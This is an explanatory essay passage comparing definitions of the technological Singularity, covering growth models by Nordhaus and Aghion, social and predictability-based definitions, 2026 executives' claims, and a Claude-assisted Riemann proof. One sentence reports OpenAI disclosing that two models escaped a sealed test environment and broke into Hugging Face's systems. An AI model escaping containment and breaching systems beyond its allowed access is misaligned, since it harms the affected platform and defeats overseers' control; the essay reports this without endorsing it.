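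If Hanson's reading of history is right, a long period of steady growth is weaker evidence against a coming singularity than it would be under Kremer's model. Kremer's model has growth accelerating continuously, so a long steady period suggests that the acceleration has stopped. Hanson instead divides growth into separate modes, and steady growth is normal until the next mode begins.

### Nordhaus's tests

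Nordhaus starts with the computer scientists' version of the Singularity, which arrives when computers achieve superintelligence and make people "economically superfluous". But he tests whether the American economy shows signs of heading for 20% growth, which is a different question.

In his model, the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers or producers switch to something when it becomes cheaper. The cheaper thing takes a growing share of spending if the elasticity is above 1 and a shrinking share if it is below 1. Computers became about 10% cheaper each year relative to other goods. With an elasticity of 1.25, their share of consumption would rise from 2% in 2000 to 2.6% ten years later, which is almost exactly what happened. If information technology could replace other inputs this easily across the whole economy, production would come to depend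 almost entirely on the fastest-improving input.

Nordhaus simulated such an economy with a constant number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25, and technology that makes capital 10% more productive each year. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then explodes after about 70 years. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, but their wages also soar because total output grows faster than their share shrinks.

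An economy on this path should show certain signs in advance. Nordhaus looked for seven of them in American data.

| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | A slight shift the other way, which lowers consumption growth by up to 0.1 points a year | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | An average of 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | Negative |
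| Capital receives a growing share of income | A rise of almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods become cheaper at an increasing rate, relative to wages | A fall of 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital grew slightly more slowly than output | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
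| Wage growth rises | 2.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% from 2000 to 2013 | Negative |

The two positive results suggest that a singularity is far off. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. At the rate of increase since 2000, that would happen in 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of the capital stock. Nordhaus published a revised version of the paper in a journal in 2021. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, reports the same conclusion, that no singularity is likely before 2100.

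In a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson points out that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The tests can therefore detect a slow shift from labour to capital that would be visible decades ahead. They are good evidence that no such shift was far advanced by 2014, but they would not detect in advance a new kind of machine that arrived suddenly and could do most people's work. None of the tests compares a machine's abilities with a person's.

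### Superhuman machines in an ordinary economy

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, expected computers to match people without causing an economic singularity. In 1965 he wrote that computers would be able to do "anything a man can do", but that automation would bring a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated" rise in productivity. Nordhaus quotes both predictions and thinks they conflict, because machines that could duplicate people would probably make productivity grow much faster. But the two are compatible if something other than intelligence limits output.

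Aghion and colleagues explain how that could happen:

1. Production requires many different tasks, and doing more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. In economic terms, the elasticity of substitution is below 1.
2. Machines take over some of the tasks, so the results of those tasks become plentiful and cheap.
3. Because buyers can't substitute much, they spend a smaller share of their income on the cheap things and a larger share on whatever is still scarce. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol.
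4. The tasks that improve slowly therefore make up more and more of the economy, and overall growth falls towards the rate at which those tasks improve.

For example, if thinking and physical work matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the two amounts, 2/(1/x + 1/y). Output is 1 when both amounts are 1, and it rises to about 1.8 if machines produce ten times as much thinking. Even an infinite amount of thinking raises it only to 2, because every product still needs physical work. If thinking accounts for only 2% of spending at the start, an infinite amount of it raises output by about 2%.

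Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, but growth stays steady and capital's share of income levels off at about a third. People earn the other two thirds for doing a vanishing share of the tasks, because those tasks are essential and machines can't yet do them.

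The same reasoning applies to a superintelligence that is limitlessly productive at some tasks but not at others. Between the Second World War and 2016, the fastest computers became about 100 billion times faster, but economic growth did not accelerate. Power stations improved only modestly over that period, partly because thermodynamics limits how much of a fuel's heat they can turn into work. Research may also have limits if the easiest discoveries come first. Aghion and colleagues compare it to fishing, where AI might provide better fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond".

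The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a superintelligence couldn't do much to improve the slow tasks. Earlier computers were fast at arithmetic but couldn't design a better power station, which a superintelligence presumably could. Aghion and colleagues accept that output would also explode if greater intelligence kept speeding up progress in physical technology. They suggest that natural laws might limit this progress, but the limit may be far above current productivity. If physical work could become 1,000 times more productive, output could double about ten times, which would take 38 years at 20% growth. Such a limit would rule out infinite output but not the singularity that Nordhaus defines.

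Besides physical limits, institutions and incentives could hold back growth. A machine might invent a hundred excellent drugs in a week, but regulators would still want years of clinical trials. Companies might take decades to reorganise their work around the machine. Its owners might keep it secret, in which case it would add nothing to measured output. Very fast innovation could even discourage investment. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which each innovation needs a step by machines and then one by human researchers. If each innovation almost immediately makes the previous one obsolete, nobody can profit from paying for the human step, and growth tapers off. In all these cases, machines could be more intelligent than every human while the economy grew at 2% a year.

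### An explosion without superhuman machines

Growth could also explode while people remained more intelligent than any machine. Aghion and colleagues show this with a model in which machines do only some of the work:

Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α) and A' = K^β S^λ A^φ

Y is output, A is technology, K is capital, L is the number of workers and S is the number of researchers. Machines do a fraction α of the tasks in production and a fraction β of the tasks in research. As in the growth equation, φ measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. The exponent σ measures how strongly technology raises output, and λ does the same for the effect of researchers on progress. Output becomes infinite in finite time if

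σβ / ((1 − α)(1 − φ)) > 1.

If α, β and φ are all one half, the left side equals 2σ, so any σ above one half is enough. People would still be doing half the tasks in factories and half in laboratories. With φ at one half, knowledge alone would not grow explosively. The extra push comes from capital, because better technology raises output, some of the output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research. (Jones has since noted on his copy of the paper that one step of the published proof is wrong, and that the economist Philip Trammell has supplied a correct proof.)

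This model assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. Aghion and colleagues consider a value below 1 more natural, and in that case growth explodes only if machines can do every task. Robots could meet this condition while doing every job a little worse than an average worker, and they might still be so cheap that companies used them everywhere. The economy could then expand by building more of them. If people invest a quarter of output, and each £1 of machines produces 40p of output a year, the stock of machines grows by 10% a year before wear and tear. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, the stock grows by 20%. Growth could therefore explode even if every robot were less intelligent than the average adult, the lowest of the usual baselines for human intelligence.

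### Transformative AI and the forecasts of 2026

Some people who study AI avoid the word "singularity" and talk about "transformative AI", which they also define by its effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy used the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He noted that such a system might still lack many human abilities. His definition is looser than Nordhaus's because it sets no growth rate and no time limit. The industrial revolution took well over a century, and AI that changed the world at that pace might never push annual growth to 20%.

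Recent growth forecasts differ widely, mostly because forecasters disagree about how strong bottlenecks will be. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones writes that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. He thinks that automating intelligence could well raise it, but that "weak links", the tasks that hold back all the others, will probably slow the acceleration. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees, and stresses that Jones expects this even though he fully accepts that AI's abilities are growing very fast.

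Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti tried to measure the effect of weak links so far. They attribute about half of past economic growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Their preliminary estimate is that the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. The February abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), gives a gap of at least 5 points on a slightly different comparison.

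Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports a result in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion becomes detectable only some time after 2100. Spread over 14 years, 4% adds less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a much faster scenario, in which every automated task improves as quickly as computer chips have and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, still below Nordhaus's 20%. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

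Growth of 13% a year would double the economy in under six years, so these forecasters could all agree that AI will be extraordinarily capable and still disagree about whether life in 2040 will look familiar. They disagree mostly about which tasks machines will still be unable to do, and how easily the rest of the economy can work around those tasks. Growth data can't yet settle the disagreement, because the long American record of 2% growth is consistent in 2026 with both the slower forecasts and the faster ones, which put most of the acceleration in later years.

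### What each definition is good for

An advantage of an economic definition is that statistical agencies already publish output figures every quarter, so anyone can check whether growth has passed 20%. There is no comparable measure of whether machines are more intelligent than people.

But output is a late and indirect sign of what machines can do. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. If more intelligent machines eventually accelerate growth, tests of their abilities should show the improvement before growth figures do. A government worried about losing control of such machines would want the earlier signal, even if it was harder to interpret, while a finance ministry forecasting tax revenue would be better off with the growth figures.

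The growth figures also have gaps, such as valuing free services at zero. Nordhaus estimated that Americans' personal use of the internet was worth about $135 billion in 2015, or 0.7% of output, and that counting it would have raised annual growth since 1995 by only 0.04 percentage points. The assumptions he lists come to about $400 billion, but even that would add only about 0.1 percentage points a year, so omissions of this size couldn't hide an economic singularity.

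A bigger difference between the two definitions is how they weight tasks. Comparing intelligences is hard because nobody agrees on how much each ability should count. Output statistics weight tasks by market price, but prices fall as machines take over. Around 1900, employers paid well for "lightning calculators", people who could add long columns of figures in their heads. Demand for the skill disappeared once mechanical calculators became common. Machines are now far better than people at arithmetic, but each sum costs so little that arithmetic counts for very little in output statistics.

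## How definitions by social change and unpredictability differ

Output statistics would also miss many of the changes people associate with a singularity. An economy could keep growing at 2% a year while its citizens stopped ageing, merged their minds with computers or let machines govern them. Several definitions therefore refer to how people live, what form their societies take, or how far ahead anyone can predict. None of these definitions requires machines to surpass human intelligence, although their proponents usually expect that to happen.

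### Transformation of human life

In a definition that Transpolitica reprints from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil describes a future period when technology will advance so fast, and affect people so deeply, that it will leave human life "irreversibly transformed". His examples of what will change range from business models to death. The book's subtitle, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, reflects his expectation that people will become largely technological.

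He expects AI to match people by 2029 and this transformation, which he calls the Singularity, to come in 2045. If the human baseline is the average adult, his AI forecast puts the intelligence-based Singularity around 2029, some 16 years before his own.

Kurzweil gets the date 2045 by extrapolating computing power. He estimates that one human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and all human brains together 10²⁶. By the mid-2040s, he calculates, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined. He considers this change profound enough to count as the Singularity.

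This calculation does not measure how people live. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year, the same spending would already give a factor of about a million in 2035. It is hard to see why a factor of a billion would transform human life if a factor of a million did not. Transpolitica's David Wood adds that hardware trends leave out software, where one breakthrough can bring much wider progress than expected, as happened with neural networks around 2012.

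Human life could change this deeply without machines surpassing human intelligence. Suppose researchers develop a cheap drug that stops ageing, and most of the world takes it within ten years. If accidents, violence and the remaining diseases kill one person in 1,000 each year, people will live about another 1,000 years on average. Pensions, inheritance, careers and marriage would all need new rules, and few people would want to go back. Yet the machines of the time might still be no more intelligent than those of 1990. Vinge remarked in 1998 that to live for a million years he would have to become "something greater". Very long lives might therefore eventually lead to superhuman minds, but those minds wouldn't have to be machines.

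Machine intelligence could also surpass human intelligence without changing daily life much. Suppose the best machine outperforms every human at every cognitive task but costs £10 million an hour to run. Governments might consult it during a pandemic, but nobody would ask it to teach a class or plan a kitchen.

Machines might change the world slowly even if they were cheaper. In Hanson's 1998 *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations before it could achieve much. He expected progress to speed up, but not sharply enough to count as a singularity. If the superintelligence is a machine, More's forecast still includes a Singularity in the intelligence-based sense, and he denies only that its effects would be sudden.

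Social transformation is also a matter of degree. Around 1800, about four in ten children worldwide died before the age of five, compared with fewer than one in 25 today. This decline changed family life profoundly, but it took two centuries, and no single year stands out as the turning point. Kurzweil doesn't specify how much has to change or how quickly, so a reader could apply his definition to the last 200 years or reserve it for something far more drastic. His definition therefore allows for a gradual singularity of the kind Altman describes, in which each year might feel fairly ordinary.

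The word "irreversibly" adds another difficulty, because nobody can be sure that a change is permanent until long afterwards. If machines surpassed human intelligence and a war in 2070 then returned everyone to the life of 1950, the Singularity would have happened by the machine-intelligence definition but not by Kurzweil's.

### A new level of organisation

Other writers focus on a new form of organisation. The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin wrote about "metasystem transitions". Sandberg explains that in such a transition, several systems become parts of a larger one and a new level of control emerges above them. Under a definition based on this idea, the Singularity occurs if and only if humanity, or a large part of it, goes through a metasystem transition.

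The standard examples come from biology. Single cells joined to form multicellular organisms, and some animals formed societies. At first, the new level of control does little more than coordinate the parts. Later the parts specialise, the control becomes more effective, and the parts often come to depend on the whole. A liver cell can't survive alone, although its distant single-celled ancestors did. Turchin describes the mind in the same way, with control over reflexes producing learned associations, control over associations producing human thought, and control over thought producing culture.

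Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, expects the next transition to produce a global superorganism fairly soon. He thinks scarce resources favour technologies that do more with less, and that people increasingly coordinate through "stigmergy", influencing one another through a shared environment. Ants do this with scent trails, and people do it when they edit the same online encyclopedia. When one person finds a solution, it spreads to everyone else, so improving the shared medium speeds up later improvements.

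Heylighen compares this process to a model of population, N, and technology, T:

N' = a(bT − N)N and T' = cNT

The population N grows towards bT, the number of people that current technology can support. If N stays close to that limit, T' is roughly bcT². This is the growth equation with φ = 2, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Neither equation has a term for machine intelligence. Population growth fell below this curve in the 1970s, which Heylighen interprets as a switch to having fewer children and investing more in each. That is plausible, but it makes the model harder to test, because both fast and slow population growth now seem to fit it.

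A transition to a new level of social organisation could happen without machines surpassing human intelligence. Suppose people have implants that share sensations and intentions so closely that a whole city acts as one body, and its inhabitants can no longer manage on their own. The implants only pass on signals, so all the thinking still takes place in human brains.

Conversely, machines could surpass people without anything becoming part of a larger whole. Suppose twenty companies each own a machine more intelligent than any human and hire it out as a consultant. The clients still make the decisions, and the companies compete as before.

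Sandberg calls this model largely qualitative and points out that the transition is undefined without a detailed account of how the parts behave. The transition is also hard to date because the new control starts out weak. People already depend on worldwide networks of trade and communication that nobody fully controls, so humanity's transition arguably began decades or even centuries ago.

### The prediction horizon

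Vinge's 1993 essay makes claims about both superhuman minds and our ability to predict the future. He describes the Singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded", and reports that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". In 1998 he explained the singularity metaphor more cautiously, as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is necessary. This is a much weaker claim than an opaque wall implies, because a complicated description can still support predictions.

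Defining the Singularity as a prediction horizon requires specifying an observer. For a given observer, the Singularity occurs at time t if and only if that person can't use their present knowledge to make useful predictions about what happens after t. The definition also needs a standard for "useful". The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of Hanson's commentators, suggested that a future is predictable to some extent if we have reason to consider some possibilities more probable than others. Complete unpredictability is rare by this standard. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified assigning a high probability to it.

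Prediction horizons can exist without intelligent machines. Forecasters can say little about the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times as accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Human affairs can be just as sensitive to small differences. Wood quotes an 1873 essay in which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described "singular points", where a tiny influence has an enormous effect, such as "the little word which sets the world a fighting". If such a word started a nuclear war, the following century might be impossible to foresee, even if no machine were more intelligent than a person.

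Machines surpassing human intelligence might also make the future easier to predict. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that computer simulations could be larger, more detailed and more realistic than anything a human mind can model. If a superhuman machine shared its forecasts of storms, epidemics and bank failures, people could predict further ahead, provided that the machine's own actions didn't create more uncertainty than its forecasts removed.

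### Whether anyone can predict a greater mind

The main argument for placing a horizon at the crossing is that nobody can predict a mind greater than their own. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents it as a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as intelligent as the superintelligence.
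4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

At most, this proves that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. People might still predict most of them. Anyone can foresee that a good player at noughts and crosses will block an opponent who has two in a row, however intelligent the player is. The third step is also doubtful, because someone could predict a program's decisions by running an exact copy of it, which takes a computer but no great intelligence. Yampolskiy himself concludes only that people can't precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's specific actions, and he accepts that they could still do better than random guessing.

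In chess, the result can be easier to predict than the moves. Yampolskiy notes that Deep Blue's developers didn't know which move it would choose on each turn but could predict that it would try to win. If a spectator had an even chance of guessing each move by one of today's best programs, the chance of guessing 40 in a row would be 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But if the ratings of programs and people can be compared, the spectator can be well over 90% sure that the program will beat Magnus Carlsen in any one game. The spectator would have to play as well as the program to predict every move, but can predict the winner just by knowing which player is stronger and that both want to win.

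Yampolskiy quotes the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this state of knowledge. As a program becomes more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. Wood gives a similar example, although his definition of the Singularity includes outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. If a terrorist wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay, nobody can predict when it will explode, only that the explosion will be devastating.

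Chess is an unusually favourable case, though, because the rules fix the goal and allow only three results. If designers misunderstood the goal of a machine that ran a country, they might be confident that it would achieve its goal without knowing what that goal was. The machine might also use facts that people hadn't discovered. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that compares this with how people in the 10th century would have been unable to cope with what people in the 20th could do. The comparison is a good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't tie them to greater intelligence, because people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. He also quotes the point that a machine less competent than people could surprise them by searching among options that they find hard to handle.

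### Bostrom, Hanson and Vinge on what is knowable

In his comment in Hanson's collection, Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge had combined: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that the future would become unpredictable. He asked whether, if the first two came true but the future remained predictable, we should say that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom rightly called this a verbal question. Under the intelligence-based definition, there would be a Singularity in this case if the superintelligence were a machine.

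Bostrom doubted that the future would be unpredictable. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing machines would behave in some economically rational ways. He also thought that the creators could influence the machines' values, so anyone who knew what the creators valued could predict a great deal about the world the machines would make. He objected that people who believed nothing after the Singularity was knowable would have no reason to try to make it go well.

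Some of these predictions are safer than others. The speed of light will limit any machine if current physics is right. Nielsen similarly proposed studying what physics and computer science rule out. The prediction based on values depends on the creators building what they intend. Bostrom mentioned in 1998 that they might make mistakes, and in his 2014 book he treated giving a machine the intended values as a difficult unsolved problem.

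Hanson focused on Vinge's comparison of people facing superhuman minds with goldfish facing people. He argued that goldfish can't understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. People can, so they should be able to understand a greater mind at least in general terms, perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He made the weaker claim that superhuman minds would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", though he still intuitively favoured the stronger one. He could also imagine a superhuman mind with extraordinarily good intuition but a conscious part no deeper than a person's.

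During the open email discussion that followed, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Nine days later, Hanson complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". On this reading, Vinge expected unpredictability as a consequence but did not make it part of his definition. His concept is then close to the intelligence-based definition, except that it includes superhuman people and mentions big changes.

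### Observers and degrees

A prediction horizon always depends on who is predicting. Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators, thought that civilisation had already become so complicated that most people could not foresee how it would develop, so for them the Singularity had arrived. Engineers building a new machine may expect results that astonish everyone else. The horizon also moves as people learn. Few people in 1990 could have described the internet of 2010, but in 2009 it was easy. Someone who keeps up with events may therefore never reach the horizon.

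The intelligence-based definition mostly avoids this problem. Once people have specified which humans, machines and tasks to compare and how to measure time, the result doesn't depend on what anyone knows. A machine's designer and someone who knows little about it can disagree about whether it is ahead, but they can't both be right. People can still dispute which comparison to use, but they can write one down and keep to it, whereas a horizon can move whenever the observer learns something new.

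The intelligence-based definition also has a problem with matters of degree, because machines may pass people in different abilities over many years. A social definition could set an exact threshold, as Nordhaus did for economic growth. It might require half of all adults to change occupation within five years, but there is no obvious reason to choose half instead of a third. Human performance is an existing threshold, although people disagree about which humans to use. The period of mixed results would also end clearly, when people no longer lead at any task, whereas social change has no clear end because life can always change further.

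### The case for defining by consequences

Most people are interested in machine intelligence because of how it might affect their lives, including whether their children will have work, who will govern them and whether they will be safe. A social definition refers to such changes directly. It also fits von Neumann's remark, which was about human affairs being unable to continue as before. Most listeners would feel misled if someone used "the Singularity" for a machine that outscored everyone on every test but changed nothing else.

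Historians often name periods after their consequences. They usually date the Industrial Revolution from about 1760, when new machines began to change how people in Britain worked and where they lived, rather than from 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine that could do the work of several horses. By analogy, machines surpassing human intelligence would be an event in the history of computing, and the Singularity would be whatever upheaval followed.

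A social definition also includes changes that comparing machine and human intelligence would miss, such as the effects of millions of cheap but unexceptional machines. But it can group events that need very different responses. An anti-ageing drug and a machine takeover could both transform life irreversibly, but the drug would require new pension rules, while the takeover would require a way to regain control.

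Newcomen's engine also shows how comparing abilities can give people time to think about social change before it happens. In 1712, about 50 years before the usual starting date of the Industrial Revolution, someone who compared the engine with horses could have begun to consider what such machines might do to working life, though the comparison would not have shown what the effects would be.

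## Whether machine intelligence has already superseded human intelligence

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies said that the Singularity had begun or was close. Most of them didn't define the word, so it's hard to tell which of their claims concern intelligence.

### Who said what in 2026

In May, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing at the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. The phrase could mean that the singularity is still ahead or that its early stages have already begun. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* lists him among those who think they have begun.

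Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman made his remark about being "in the singularity" on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July, and added "This is the moment". A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

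In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and that this was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He expected systems that could work out new insights to arrive in 2026, and thought robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. He described a gradual change in which people soon take each new ability for granted.

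If the singularity is a process of that kind, people can be "in" it long before any machine is more intelligent than they are. That would make the July remark a much weaker claim than it sounds. The remark could also be true under the intelligence-based definition if machines surpass people gradually, in one ability after another. But this gradual overtaking began decades ago with arithmetic, so it hardly explains why July 2026 was "the moment".

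Journalists defined the singularity in their own ways. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, wrote that Altman meant technology that can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez described a threshold at which AI surpasses humans, and Live Science described one beyond which people can't predict how the technology will advance. Checking Altman's claim would require different evidence for each definition.

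Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had been making similar statements for longer. In July he replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about recent advances in AI. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* quotes a stronger statement, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) dates that post to 11:26 UTC on 22 November 2026. Musk was answering a joke by the commentator Liv Boeree about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had announced that he had solved it with Claude. Musk didn't name the model he considered superintelligent.

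This 2026 claim comes closest to the intelligence-based definition because it infers a Singularity from superintelligence alone. But Musk doesn't seem to be comparing AI with humanity as a whole. In July 2025 he wrote that AI was much smarter than most people but not yet smarter than all people on all matters, and he expected it to overtake humanity in about five years, according to Dnes.bg's *Мъск*. A year later he again predicted that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in about five years, according to Ekonomist's *Elon Musk’tan yapay zeka uyarısı*.

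Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a long post on the same day as Musk's and, unlike Musk, gave an argument. He wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", which Lichtenberg (2026) used as a headline.

### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained after Altman's podcast that none of these executives had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus therefore tried several definitions and found that none had been met. He argued that technology is still under human control, because "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off". He added that people have not merged with machines, as Kurzweil expects them to, and have not lost the ability to see ahead. He also pointed out that companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly rehiring.

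These points answer claims that use "superseded" in a different sense. Rehiring shows that machines have not replaced workers as fast as some employers hoped, and our ability to switch machines off shows that they have not displaced us.

Marcus's remaining objection concerns intelligence. He quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and calls the idea that we have reached that point "laughable". As evidence he uses ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, which a machine "as good or better than the best human" ought to manage. Live Science mentions three of them: writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. By Marcus's count, AI could do no more than two of the ten.

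Marcus made the count himself, before the results of November. Even so, few people would claim that machines had done all ten tasks. The tasks are a fair test of whether machines have surpassed the best expert in each field, but they don't work well for any lower standard, since the average adult can't write an Oscar-winning screenplay either. Marcus writes that we aren't there "no matter how you slice it", but he never uses the average adult as a baseline, and the case that machines have surpassed human intelligence is strongest on that comparison.

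### Whether the question makes sense

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that the question of whether humans or machines are more intelligent "does not compute". They say there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", a point DT Next's article also makes. In their view, human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs and learns by acting in the world, whereas a language model has no body and no stake in anything. They accept that a language model will outdo nearly all people at drafting a contract, writing code or explaining a diagnosis with empathy, while failing at things any child can do.

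If the claim that machines have surpassed human intelligence makes no sense, it can't be true or false, so Riemer and Peter can't deny it any more than Altman can assert it. Yet they do deny it earlier in the article, where they list "machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence" as one of two features of the singularity and write that OpenAI's systems deliver neither.

Their examples also show that machines and people can still be compared one task at a time. They are willing to rank machines above people at drafting contracts, but they rule out a single overall ranking for a machine that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

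### What the Riemann proof shows

The best evidence that machines have surpassed people in an important field comes from mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about where the zeta function equals zero. It implies that the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as possible. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude.

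He published it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Such a check has one well-known weakness. Lean can confirm that an argument establishes the statement at the top of the file, but somebody still has to make sure that this statement is the famous problem. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof after checking four things:

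1. The statement of the hypothesis was the one already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where specialists had examined it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was identical to Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the argument. Two of them came with their own proofs that they could not accept a false one.

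On 25 November Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of the proof that was more than 200 times shorter, with about 76,000 lines excluding comments and blank lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it a day later. The proof is therefore very probably correct. It is harder to say whether it shows that a machine is a better mathematician than any human, because Alpöge and Claude worked together.

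The approach was mostly Alpöge's. In 1969 the mathematician Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement for a simpler system that resembles the whole numbers, using a technique from calculus that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out that the chain's length had to be √X for a sum with X terms. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

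Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that a brilliant mathematician had guided Claude for months. As far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone, and he adds that if AGI had arrived, the human guide would have been unnecessary. That inference again depends on the baseline. The average adult could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis even with a guide, so a machine that needed Alpöge's help might still be far above the average adult at mathematics.

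The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* reprints a remark by the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz, who described the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". The comparison is a good one because a horse can be faster than its jockey and still be unable to enter a race by itself. In this case, though, nobody knows how much the horse could do without the jockey.

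Researchers could test this by giving some unsolved problems of similar difficulty to mathematicians alone, some to the model alone and some to both together. If the model alone did as well as the pairs, and both did better than the mathematicians alone, machines would have passed the best human mathematicians at proving theorems. Nobody can run this test on the Riemann hypothesis any more, and one success by one pair can't replace the experiment.

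There are hints that the human part may not always need someone as gifted as Alpöge. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results from the same ten days in November, including solutions to several conjectures in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Some came from a 16-year-old pupil who ran an AI system of her own design on a laptop. The article also lists a framework for combining gravity with quantum theory and a new way to define the Standard Model of particle physics, but it describes these only as "candidate" and "proposed", and neither has the kind of check that Lean provides for a proof.

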